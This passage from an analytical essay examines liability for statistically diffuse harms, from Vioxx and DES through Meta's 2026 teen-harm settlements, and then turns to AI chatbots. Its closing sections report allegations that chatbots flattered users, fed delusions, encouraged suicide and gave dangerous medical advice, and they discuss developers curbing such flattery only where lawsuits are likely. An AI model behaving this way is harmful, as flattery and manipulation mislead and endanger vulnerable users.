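APPROVe recorded 46 clotting events among people taking Vioxx and 26 among those taking the placebo, a ratio of 1.77. But the Vioxx group spent less time in the trial, roughly 3,070 patient-years against 3,330. Dividing one yearly rate by the other gives the relative risk of 1.92 that *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* reports. The probability of causation is

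**(1.50 − 0.78) / 1.50 = 48%**

If this figure were the only evidence, every patient would narrowly lose under the more-likely-than-not rule. Yet in November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims from people who had had a heart attack or stroke while taking Vioxx.

One reason is that 1.92 was imprecise, and other figures were available. With so few events, the true relative risk could plausibly have been between about 1.2 and 3.1, which means a probability of causation of 16 to 68 per cent. The 1.92 figure also combined several kinds of injury. *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* reports 19 non-fatal heart attacks among 1,287 people on Vioxx and 6 among 1,299 on the placebo, a relative risk of 3.2. *Rofecoxib and Cardiovascular Adverse Events in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* reports a relative risk of 2.66 in another placebo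 trial.

| Trial and injury | Compared with | Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPROVe, all clotting events | Placebo | 1.92 | 48% |
| APPROVe, non-fatal heart attacks | Placebo | 3.2 | 69% |
| VIGOR, all cardiovascular events | Naproxen | 2.37 | 58% |
| Colorectal cancer trial, cardiovascular events | Placebo | 2.66 | 62% |

A patient's lawyer could choose the most favourable of these figures, and a patient with no other risk factors could argue that her own probability was even higher. Merck could reply that the heart-attack result was based on only 25 cases, and that VIGOR used twice the daily dose given in APPROVe. Neither side could be sure which argument a jury would accept.

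Merck also had reason to worry about how juries would see its conduct. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, documents from the litigation showed that the company had manipulated trial data to play down the risks, and a published report of one trial left out some of the deaths. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx* (Heinley, 2006), a company representative called any suggestion that Merck had acted improperly "simply false".

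Trials are expensive even for a company that wins. If each trial had cost Merck $1 million, 5,000 trials would have cost more than the settlement. A company facing thousands of claims with close to even odds may therefore pay for a harm that few patients could prove. The maker of the AI assistant in the fraud example would have much less reason to settle, because the assistant's relative risk is only 1.05.

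| | Thalidomide | DES (daughters' cancers) | Vioxx |
|---|---|---|---|
| From exposure to injury | About 8 months | About 20 years | Months to years |
| From first sale or approval to withdrawal | About 4 years | 24 years | 5 years |
| People hurt | More than 10,000 | Perhaps 1,300 to 2,700 | Perhaps 100,000 or more |
| What companies paid | Some payments, mainly in Germany or from distributors | Nothing in most early cases | $4.85 billion |

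The Vioxx settlement shows that a company can pay heavily for harm that is visible only in statistics. But it came to only about $48,500 for each of the estimated 100,000 extra heart attacks, and it depended on trials that compared the drug with a placebo.

### Dividing liability by market share

By 1980 courts had decided most of the completed DES cases in the companies' favour because the daughters could not identify the manufacturer. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed a daughter to recover damages without identifying the manufacturer if she sued companies that together had sold a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company then had to pay a portion of her damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made her mother's pills. One company had already been dismissed from the case after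 showing that it began making DES only after the plaintiff was born.

Suppose DES injured 1,000 women, each of whom lost $1 million, and one company made a tenth of the pills. That company probably caused about 100 of the injuries, or $100 million of harm. If no woman can identify which company made the pills that injured her, the company pays nothing under the usual rule. Under market-share liability, it owes each woman $100,000, or $100 million in total. This is proportional liability applied to the question of which company made the product. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court confirmed that no company has to cover another's share, so a woman who sues companies with 70 per cent of the market recovers at most 70 per cent of her loss.

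The *Sindell* court expected its rule to encourage safety, but the rule gives each company only a weak reason to pay for research. Suppose a $150 million study would have revealed the danger in time to prevent all $1 billion of harm. A company with a tenth of the market would save only $100 million in damages, so it would not pay for the study alone. If ten such companies split the cost, each would spend $15 million to save $100 million. DES makers had pooled their safety data in 1941, when they first sought approval for other uses of the drug, but only because the FDA asked them to.

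Three other states had adopted versions of the rule by 1990. Washington let a woman sue a single company and presumed that the defendants had equal shares until they proved otherwise. New York based each company's share on national sales and made a company pay even if it could show that it had not made the pills the woman's mother took. Wisconsin let juries consider whether each company had tested DES or warned about it, which gave companies a more direct reason to do both.

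Most courts that considered the idea rejected it. The Supreme Court of Illinois rejected Smith's claim partly because reliable sales figures did not exist. After spending more than four weeks trying to work out market shares, a Los Angeles judge concluded, "That data doesn't exist." The Illinois court also objected that a daughter would have less reason to look for the real manufacturer, and that companies would have to insure against injuries from their competitors' products. Iowa's highest court thought such a large change should come from legislators. Missouri's highest court argued that the rule would discourage drug research and do little for safety, because companies would face liability however careful they were.

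Courts and legislatures have since restricted the rule further. Reed Smith's *The Continuing Demise of Market Share Liability*, a survey by a law firm that defends companies, reports that Georgia has banned it by statute and Wisconsin's legislature has narrowed it sharply. The firm found only one setback for companies since 2010, a 2015 New Hampshire decision about a petrol additive. In June 2026 a federal court in Pennsylvania refused to apply the rule to ultra-processed foods because the products were not interchangeable and the plaintiff could not realistically sue most of the market.

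AI assistants would probably fail the same test, since different models give different answers. Market-share liability also addresses only who made a product. It would not have helped the mothers with breast cancer, whose main difficulty was showing that DES had caused their disease.

### Did liability change what companies sold?

Companies have said that lawsuits led them to withdraw drugs. The court in *Brown* listed several examples from manufacturers. The maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, withdrew it in 1983, when insurance cost almost as much as the drug earned. Lawsuits over a combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from one in 1978 to 219 in 1985, and only two manufacturers were left. The price of a dose rose from 11 cents in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, of which $8 was a reserve for insurance.

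These examples fit selection better than intention. Companies gave up products that attracted lawsuits, but nothing in the examples suggests they switched to products whose harms were harder to trace. When a child falls ill after a vaccination, or a baby is born with a defect after the mother took a drug, the link can look obvious to the parents, and they may sue even if something else was responsible, as seems to have happened with Bendectin.

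*Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2014) compared American states that capped punitive damages with states that did not. Doctors wrote 2.3 per cent more prescriptions per visit in the states without caps, where drug companies face larger awards. Standard theory predicts fewer prescriptions in those states, because liability should discourage the sale of risky products.

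The result depended on whether doctors could also be liable.

| State's rule for doctors | Difference in prescriptions where drug companies faced more liability |
|---|---|
| No cap on non-economic damages | 7.4% more |
| Cap on non-economic damages, such as for pain | 5.2% fewer |

Helland and colleagues suggest that patients' lawyers often go easy on a doctor who will testify against the drug company, because the testimony makes punitive damages easier to win. Doctors therefore risk less and prescribe more freely in states where the company could owe more. This effect largely disappears in states where a cap already protects doctors. The company sells the same drug nationwide and has little reason to change it for one state. The figures in the table do not adjust for other differences between states, but the researchers found a similar pattern after adjusting for them.

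This is evidence that increasing a manufacturer's liability does not always reduce use of its product. The study measured prescriptions, so it does not show whether companies developed or tested drugs differently. For AI, the result suggests that increasing model developers' liability could encourage the businesses that use their models to take more risks, if those businesses expect to pay less themselves.

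Regulators can impose large costs too. Higgins (2018) found that drug companies lost an average of between $569 million and $882 million when regulators forced a change to a drug's label. Only $186 million came from lower sales of the drug over the rest of its patent, and Higgins attributed the remainder to a decline in future innovation. A company therefore has a strong financial reason to avoid evidence of even a small statistical risk. It could do so by making a safer drug, or by influencing what its trials reveal.

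*Reporting bias in medical research* provides evidence of the second response. It describes a trial of celecoxib, a drug similar to Vioxx, whose published results covered six months and showed fewer stomach ulcers than with other painkillers. When the article appeared, its authors already had the full 12-month results, which showed no such advantage. This resembles the incentive not to test, except that the data existed and readers saw only some of them. In these cases, companies seem to have made harm harder to trace by controlling the evidence rather than by choosing a different drug.

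### The victims of a delayed drug

The people harmed when a regulator approves a drug are easier to identify than those harmed when it waits. Suppose 10,000 people die of a disease each year, and a new drug would save 1,000 of them but kill 50 others through a rare and unmistakable side effect. If the regulator approves the drug, 50 families know what happened and can blame the agency. If it waits a year for more evidence, 950 more people die than if it had approved the drug. But each of the 10,000 bereaved families has only a 10 per cent chance of having lost someone the drug would have saved, and most will never have heard of the drug.

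The regulator therefore has the same kind of incentive as a company that prefers diffuse harm. It can avoid blame by choosing the mistake whose victims nobody can identify, even if that mistake kills far more people. This incentive may lead a regulator to hold a product back too long, whereas it may lead a company to release one too readily.

Thalidomide shows how strongly caution can be rewarded. Frances Kelsey, an FDA doctor, resisted pressure to approve the drug because of reports of nerve damage and concern about its effects in pregnancy. President Kennedy gave her an award for averting a disaster in the United States. She deserved it, but an official who approves a good drug a year early saves people who will never know they were in danger. Her case is evidence that regulators have more to lose from approving a harmful drug than from delaying a good one, but not that they generally wait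 too long.

Courts have considered the harm that delaying a drug can cause. In *Brown*, the California court held that a drug company should not have to pay for harm from dangers that nobody could have known about when it sold the drug. It reasoned that holding a drug back until scientists could identify every side effect would usually do more harm than good.

Fear of visible victims also does little to protect patients from diffuse harm after approval. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* estimates that one group of drugs for irregular heartbeats killed about 50,000 Americans a year in the 1980s. The patients already had heart disease, so their deaths did not look unusual. An early trial had recorded nine deaths among people taking such a drug and one among those taking a placebo, but nobody had published the results.

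### Who decides whether the evidence exists

When companies began selling DES for pregnancy, American law required evidence of safety before a new drug went on sale. But in 1952 the FDA declared DES no longer a new drug, so any manufacturer could sell it without further testing. After thalidomide, Congress in 1962 required manufacturers to prove in well-controlled studies that a new drug worked, in addition to showing that it was safe. Companies can no longer sell a new drug without running trials, which removes much of the advantage of ignorance that Wagner described for chemicals.

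Trials before approval still miss many small or delayed risks. The difference between Vioxx and the placebo in APPROVe became statistically significant only after 18 months. Companies could also leave unfavourable trials unpublished. In *How a New Understanding of Drug or Drug Class Pharmacology Often Drives Drug Development*, an interview, the cardiologist Steven Nissen describes how this began to change. New York's attorney general had sued GlaxoSmithKline for not publishing negative trials of an antidepressant, and the settlement required the company to disclose the results of all its trials. Nissen and a colleague found the results on a public website and used them to investigate whether the company's diabetes drug Avandia harmed the heart.

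In 2007 Congress required many trial results to be published and let the FDA order safety studies of drugs already on sale. It also told the agency to build a system for monitoring these drugs, which became Sentinel. Insurers and health-care organisations keep their patients' records in a common format and run the FDA's queries on them. The agency can then compare, for example, heart attack rates among people taking a drug and similar patients who are not, without the manufacturer's help.

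European health records suggest that such a system might have flagged Vioxx about four years before Merck withdrew it. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* searched several countries' databases as if monitoring the drug from its launch. By the third quarter of 2000, the data gave a relative risk of 4.5 for heart attacks. The researchers knew in advance which drug and injury to look for, while a real system has to check many combinations and will raise some false alarms. People who need strong painkillers may also differ from other patients in ways that affect their hearts. The signal could have justified a placebo trial years earlier, though it would not have proved that Vioxx was dangerous.

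Sentinel works because pharmacies record who received a drug and hospitals record who had a heart attack, for their own purposes. The manufacturer controls neither record, so it cannot prevent anyone from calculating the heart attack rate among people who received its drug, though it can dispute what that rate means.

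## Evidence from recommender systems

Unlike a drug company, a social media company keeps most of the records that could reveal its product's effects. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, knows which posts it showed each user and how long the user looked at them. It can also give some users a different version of an app and compare the results. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle American states' claims about harm to children and teenagers, though few of those teenagers could have proved what the apps did to them.

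### How a ranked feed spreads harm

A *recommender system* is software that chooses what to show each user. Facebook and Instagram have far more posts than anyone could read, so the software predicts how a user will react to each one and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. In simplified form, a post's score is

**w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × expected seconds of viewing**

The software estimates the probabilities *P* from past behaviour, and the company chooses the weights *w*. Suppose the weights are 1 for a like, 5 for a comment and 0.1 for each second of viewing. A friend's picnic photo has a 30 per cent chance of a like, a 2 per cent chance of a comment and an expected viewing time of 4 seconds, so it scores 0.8. A stranger's dieting video has a 10 per cent chance of a like, a 4 per cent chance of a comment and an expected viewing time of 20 seconds. It scores 2.3, so the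 user sees it first. Nobody at the company decided to show her dieting videos, and the formula has no term for how she feels afterwards.

One video probably makes little difference. Over several months, a feed full of such videos might make one user slightly more anxious, while another user sees football clips and feels no worse. Instagram has 2 billion daily users, according to Michigan Public (2026), so even a very small average effect could involve millions of people.

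To prove that the ranking harmed her, she would have to show how she would have felt with a different feed, which she never saw. Anxiety is also common among people who do not use Instagram, and anxious people may spend more time on their phones. Other companies may also have contributed. In one large experiment, Instagram users who went back to the app after a week's break averaged 25 minutes a day on it, out of 126 on all social media. Meta could estimate the ranking's average effect by withholding it from a randomly chosen group and comparing them with everyone else, but that would not show the effect on her.

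### What happens when people leave

Researchers have measured the effect of the whole app by paying people to stop using it. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections. They randomly chose some of those willing to leave for less than $102 to stay off Facebook for four weeks. Well-being in this group improved by 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ from the average) relative to the willing users who were not chosen. About 80 per cent of those who left said it had been good for them. Yet the median user wanted $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks, so people plainly got something from it.

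*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid about a quarter of them to leave the platform for six weeks and the rest to leave for only the first week. Everyone therefore knew the study was about leaving social media, so expectations alone were less likely to produce a difference between the groups.

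Participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Those who stayed off Facebook for the full six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations more than the comparison group, and those who stayed off Instagram by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

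These effects are small for any one person. Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. Averaged over both apps and all three questions, the improvement was equivalent to 3.8 per cent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". If that applied to all 172 million Americans who used Facebook at the time of the earlier experiment, it would be equivalent to about 6.5 million people changing their answer in this way. The true number is probably lower, because both experiments left out people who used the apps for less than 15 minutes a day.

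A court would need a relative risk. Suppose that 10 per cent of users feel bad enough to count as injured, that emotional state follows a bell curve, and that leaving the app shifts everyone by the same amount. The experiments then imply the following figures.

| Experiment | Improvement after leaving, in standard deviations | Share who would be injured without the app | Relative risk | Probability of causation |
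|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 0.09 | 8.5% | 1.18 | 15% |
| Facebook, 2020 | 0.060 | 9.0% | 1.11 | 10% |
| Instagram, 2020 | 0.041 | 9.3% | 1.08 | 7% |
| Instagram, 2020, women aged 18 to 24 | 0.111 | 8.2% | 1.22 | 18% |

On the 2020 Facebook figure, the app would have injured about 1.7 million of its 172 million users, but they would make up only one in ten of all injured users. No injured user could show from these figures alone that Facebook more likely than not caused their injury.

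The experiments included only adults, while the lawsuits concern children and teenagers. They also measured the effect of the whole app compared with whatever people did instead, so no one can say how much of the effect came from the ranking. Participants who left Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other apps, so the result may understate the harm of social media in general. Each person also left alone while most of their friends stayed, and the effect could be quite different if a whole school left together.

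### What Meta learned between 2019 and 2021

Meta had been testing ways to make its apps less stressful before either 2026 jury heard evidence. One plan, *Project Daisy*, was to hide the number of likes on other people's posts. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a working paper based on leaked company documents, describes the tests. Instagram users reported that the change was good for them and for others, but it reduced Instagram's revenue by about 1 per cent, with a margin of error almost as large. Some users disliked it because like counts helped them find popular posts.

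In March 2020, the company's researchers tentatively recommended launching it on Instagram, but called the decision "a judgment call". Instagram launched it 14 months later as an option that users had to turn on. The company dropped the plan for Facebook. Teenagers there had reacted much as they had on Instagram, but they made up only about 5 per cent of Facebook's users.

In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study called *Project Mercury*. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. School districts suing Meta obtained documents about the study. Their lawyers allege, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), that Meta stopped the research, did not publish the results, and later told Congress that it could not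 measure whether its products harmed teenage girls. One employee allegedly compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

Meta says it stopped because the study's method was flawed. According to the filing, Meta had decided internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. Participants who had read that Facebook made people unhappy might have expected to feel better without it, and answered accordingly. This is a reasonable objection to a one-week pilot, but it is also a reason to run a better study, as Meta helped to do that same year.

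In the 2020 election experiment, the comparison group also left for a week. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. The experiment could not completely rule out expectation effects either, but its result pointed in the same direction as Mercury's, so Meta was probably wrong if it took Mercury's flaw to mean that there was no effect. The experiment is also evidence against the idea that Meta simply stopped looking for such effects. But its main purpose was to study politics, it included nobody under 18, and the paper on emotional state did not appear until 2025.

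In September 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to Congress and the press. They included 19 studies of teenagers' health and well-being, with 70 recommendations in total. The *Case Study* also cites news reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, rejected a 2019 proposal to disable beauty filters, although senior colleagues, including Instagram head Adam Mosseri, supported it. In August 2021 Zuckerberg refused a request for more staff to work on addiction, self-harm and bullying.

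### The verdicts of March 2026

Two juries found against Meta within a day of each other in March 2026, on very different grounds.

In a Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, or KGM, testified that she had been hooked on social media since childhood and blamed it for making her psychological problems worse. Section 230 shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and *infinite scroll*, which keeps adding posts so a feed never ends. The jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a "substantial factor" in harming her, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A substantial factor need not be the only cause. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

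The jury found specific causation for a kind of injury that usually cannot support such a finding. The experiments do not contradict the verdict, because a jury hears about one person's history as well as the average user. But it is a single case, and Meta, which says that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", appealed in July after the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The same month, a 15-year-old from Florida dropped his case against Meta days before trial. He had settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, but received nothing from Meta. His lawyers cited the strain of a trial lasting several weeks. That strain is another reason individual suits may deter a company less than the size of the harm would suggest.

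New Mexico sued Meta under the state's Unfair Practices Act, so it did not need to prove what had happened to any one child. The jury set a penalty of $375 million. Koch (2026), in *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta*, reports that the penalty was $5,000 per violation, the legal maximum, which implies 75,000 violations. The case also concerned the sexual exploitation of children, so not all of the penalty was for diffuse harm.

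The state also argued that Meta had created a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to put $567 million into a five-year fund to address harm to young people. He compared the company to a polluting factory (Ortutay and Yu, 2026) and concluded that it must abate the nuisance "to the extent of its contributions" (MLex, 2026). This resembles proportional liability, except that the judge applied it to the problem across the whole state rather than to each child's illness.

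He also ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, about three hours a day, but PPC Land (2026) reports that he refused to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms. Meta said it would appeal.

### The settlement with 47 states

The states' federal trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

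JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the states accused Meta of using features that encouraged excessive use, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. A state can prove deception by comparing what a company told the public with what it knew, and can prove a violation of the children's privacy law by showing that the company knowingly collected a child's data without permission. Neither claim requires evidence that the child became ill. In June, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the states' claims go to trial and ruled that, if the privacy law applied, Meta had not met the notice and consent requirements.

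Penalties for each violation can add up when a product has millions of users. The states argued that the total could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Fortune (2026). Meta also faced several more weeks of testimony, and Zuckerberg had yet to testify. It settled one day after the states' lawyers questioned Mosseri about efforts to limit the safety data he saw. Like Merck in the Vioxx litigation, Meta had reason to pay even if few individual claimants could have won.

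Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that about $12 billion is guaranteed, and that the other $5 billion or so depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. Several of the settlement's design changes concern features that Meta had considered years earlier.

| Feature | What Meta did earlier | What the 2026 settlement requires for teenagers |
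|---|---|---|
| Like counts | Offered users the option to hide them from 2021 | Hidden by default |
| Appearance filters | Rejected a 2019 proposal to disable beauty filters | No filters that imitate certain cosmetic procedures |
| Ranked feed | Kept ranking as the default | Ranking remains the default, with a chronological option |
| Time limits | Made reminders to take a break the default in late 2024 | Generally two hours a day, and no access from midnight to 6 a.m. |

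If the three rivals accept similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night-time block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

The settlement does little about the ranking. Teenagers will have to opt in to the chronological feed, and most users never change their default settings. In Jackson (2026), *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University adds that the option covers only the home feed and that users tend to dislike chronological feeds. The settlement does not cover infinite scroll. The states and the New Mexico judge mostly restricted things that outsiders can easily check, such as hours of use and visible like counts. It would be much harder for outsiders to tell whether Meta had made the ranking less harmful.

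It is also unclear whether time limits target the right users. Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect of leaving between people who used the apps more than the median and those who used them less. But they studied adults, and comparing two halves of the sample could miss an effect on the heaviest users.

The payment also looks smaller beside Meta's income. Jackson puts it at about three months' profit. Spread evenly over the ten years Meta has to pay, the full $17.1 billion comes to less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion each year. Hiding like counts had reduced Instagram's revenue by a similar percentage in the tests. The settlement therefore only partly supports the late-punishment argument. It shows that a company can pay billions for harm that most victims cannot prove, but the sum may not have been enough to change Meta's decisions even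 if the company had known it in advance.

Meta may still have to pay more. The settlement leaves individuals and school districts free to sue, and an appeals court ruled in August that more than 3,000 such cases against Meta and its rivals could proceed (Mion, 2026, *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits*). *Social Media Addiction Lawsuit October 2026* (Levine, 2026), a page that advertises lawyers' services, listed 3,824 pending cases at the start of October. The four companies settled the first federal school-district case in May, and the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, expected the next to go to trial in January 2027.

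### Did the verdicts outrun the science?

In Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that social media does not seem inherently harmful to children, and that broad restrictions will hurt those it helps. He relies on Jacqueline Nesi, a Brown University psychologist who studies technology and young people. Nesi thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who cannot stop using social media even though it seriously damages their lives, but not for the vast majority. Researchers disagree about whether the term fits at all. Much of the evidence is self-reported, other researchers have not replicated some of the findings, and many heavy users show no serious impairment unless they already had other problems.

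The experiments support part of this objection. Allcott and colleagues found in the 2018 study that comparing heavy and light Facebook users would have made the harm look far larger than it was, so anyone who relied on such comparisons in court would have exaggerated it. No experiment of this size has tested the most important claim in the lawsuits, which is about teenagers.

But harm to a small group can be serious even if the average effect is tiny. If leaving Facebook improved the emotional state of 3 per cent of users by two standard deviations and did nothing for the rest, the average improvement would be 0.06 standard deviations, almost exactly what the 2020 experiment found. Those users would have a much stronger case than the average suggests. The experiment found no sign that people who were already unhappy benefited more, although it could not have identified a group that small.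 Nesi herself thinks reserving "addiction" for the worst cases strengthens the argument for holding platforms accountable.

The objection is most damaging to the Los Angeles verdict, which depended on what the apps did to one woman's mental health. It matters less to claims that Meta misled the public or collected children's data illegally, because a company can do either without making anyone addicted. In New Mexico's nuisance case and the 47-state settlement, however, the design changes make sense only if the features cause harm, and there is still little evidence that many of them do.

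### Choosing harm, failing to look, or ceasing to look

Nothing in this record shows that Meta chose engagement ranking because its harms would be hard to trace. Ranking keeps people on the app, which helps Meta sell advertising. That is enough to explain the choice, and Meta would have had the same reason to make it if every injury had been easy to prove. The by-product explanation therefore best fits Meta's decision to adopt ranking.

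This explanation fits less well after 2019, because by then Meta had measured the effects of some changes and knew roughly what they would cost. In Project Daisy, Meta left like counts visible by default and let users hide them, instead of hiding them by default and letting users turn them back on. Mixed feedback and revenue were both reasons for this choice. The leaked documents do not show anyone asking whether a teenager could prove that like counts had harmed her, but no teenager could have, so Meta had no prospect of damages to weigh against the revenue it would lose by hiding them. In this case, Meta neglected a known diffuse harm rather than steering toward one.

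There is also some evidence that Meta failed to look for users under 13. *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (Ortutay, 2026) reports testimony from Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, that the company took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to these children. The children's privacy law gives general-purpose services an obvious incentive not to check, because their duties depend largely on whether they know that a user is under 13. Béjar is a critic of the company, and Meta disputed the states' account of what it knew. But if he is right, this is the closest parallel to Wagner's argument about chemical companies that avoid testing their products.

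The evidence that Meta stopped looking for harm comes mainly from Project Mercury and is mixed, because Meta ended that study but took part in a better one. According to The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less*, Colorado's lawyer at the Oakland trial accused Meta of keeping quiet about data on how well its reminders to take a break worked, even after the states sued in 2023. This related dispute was about whether Meta shared data it had already collected.

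Leaks and lawsuits could have made Meta more reluctant to do such research, because its internal studies became some of the best evidence against it. News From The States reports that when the settlement was announced, Brian Schwalb, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., said that Meta's "own internal research confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful". He would have had less evidence to cite against a company that had never done the research. The school districts' allegations against TikTok, Google and Snapchat were mostly less detailed than those against Meta. Those companies may have behaved better, or just studied less or written less down.

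The most direct evidence of a legal chill came from Mosseri's testimony. Lawyers showed him messages between employees preparing a presentation for him about harmful content that teenagers saw on Instagram. According to Michigan Public, the messages referred to advice from Meta's lawyers to limit the data he would see, because of his exposure to litigation. If the messages are accurate, fear of lawsuits kept safety information from the person best placed to act on it. They don't show that this fear stopped Meta from collecting the data.

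In a separate dispute, a researcher suggested that Meta had deleted data from BEEF, an internal survey of harm on Instagram. Mosseri testified that the researcher was mistaken and that the company still had BEEF data. The Tech Oversight Project replied that keeping some of the data did not prove that none had been deleted.

So far, there is stronger evidence that legal risk changed who saw platforms' findings than that it reduced the number of studies. Meta stopped Project Mercury before Haugen's leak and before the states sued, so neither can explain that decision, although bad publicity may have played a part. To show that platforms now do less research, someone would still have to count the studies each company began before and after the leak, as well as those that lawyers discouraged before they started.

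The settlement may make some of this research harder to suppress. It creates an independent foundation to study teenagers' well-being, and Meta says it will supply data from users who agree to share it, according to CyberInsider. Users who agree may differ from those who refuse, and data on what people did will not show how they would have felt without the app. To find that out, the foundation would need Meta's cooperation to run an experiment like Mercury with teenagers.

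## Whether AI developers lean toward failures that are hard to trace

Like Meta, AI developers keep most of the records that could show what their products do to people. A teenager who has scrolled past ten thousand posts can seldom identify the one that hurt her, but a chatbot also leaves a dated transcript, so a family can read its last messages to their son in court. Some AI harms are therefore easier to trace than any in the cases against Meta. Others leave no useful evidence in the transcript, and if the steering claim is true, we should expect developers to drift towards products that cause those harms.

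### Which AI harms leave a case behind

The harms below run roughly from the easiest to trace to the hardest.

| Harm | Record it leaves | Competing explanations |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into another company's computers | Logs at both companies | Hardly any |
| A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice | The advice, and often what the user did next | The illness itself |
| A chatbot encourages a suicide | Messages up to the last hours | Illness, loss and other events in the person's life |
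| A chatbot feeds a delusion | Weeks of messages in which the belief grows | A psychosis that was already developing |
| Flattery leads to a bad decision | Agreeable answers | The user's own wish to go ahead |
| Dependence on a chatbot | Hours of use | Loneliness that came first |
| A shift of opinion | Answers that the user read | News, friends and advertising |
| Loss of skill | Usually nothing | Age, tiredness and ordinary error |

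A transcript supplies the proof that many of the DES daughters lacked, because it shows which product the person used and what responses she received. It cannot show what she would have done without the product. For harms in the upper half of the table, the words and the injury are often so close together, or so specific, that a jury can infer that the product caused the harm, but for those in the lower half it usually can't. For example, heavy use could mean that a chatbot made someone lonely or that a lonely person sought it out, and the log of her hours would look the same either way.

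Changes in opinion are even harder to trace. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If those systems moved one user in 200 from one side of a political question to the other, at least 3.5 million people would change their minds. Each could give reasons for the change, and few would think they had been harmed.

Loss of skill is the hardest of these harms to trace because it appears when people work without the product. Suppose accountants normally miss 10 of every 100 errors in a set of books, and those who have relied on an AI assistant for two years miss 11 when they work without it. The relative risk is 1.1, so the chance that the assistant explains any particular missed error is about 9 per cent. There is also no conversation to check, because the accountant wasn't using the assistant at the time.

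One design can cause harms in both halves of the table. A model that flatters its users may agree with one man that his restaurant will succeed and with another that his neighbours are spying on him. The second man's family might be able to sue, but the restaurant owner has no case if it fails, because many new restaurants fail anyway. A developer that feared lawsuits could train the model to stop agreeing only when a conversation shows signs of a crisis, which would prevent most of the lawsuits but leave most of the flattery. A developer that wanted to protect the most vulnerable users first would do the same.

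### What the states and families allege

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in eight state courts. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Texas also sued in October and named the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

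The eight states describe conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged suicide or violence, gave dangerous medical advice or fed users' delusions. But their main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they sued under consumer protection laws, as states had done with Meta. The Arizona Attorney General's Office announced that its suit was over deception about ChatGPT's safety.

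Individuals, who normally have to prove that ChatGPT harmed them, are also suing. The litigation group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four suits in San Francisco on the same day, adding to a dozen earlier ones.

The states also raise harms for which hardly any individual could sue. They mention damage to critical thinking, and describe flattery and the imitation of human emotion as ways to build dependency. A user whose judgement has weakened slightly can't prove it, but a state can cite the weakening as a reason why nobody should have called ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable". If courts accept that argument, diffuse harm will cost OpenAI something. But the cost will depend on what OpenAI promised, so the company could also reduce it by promising less without changing the product.

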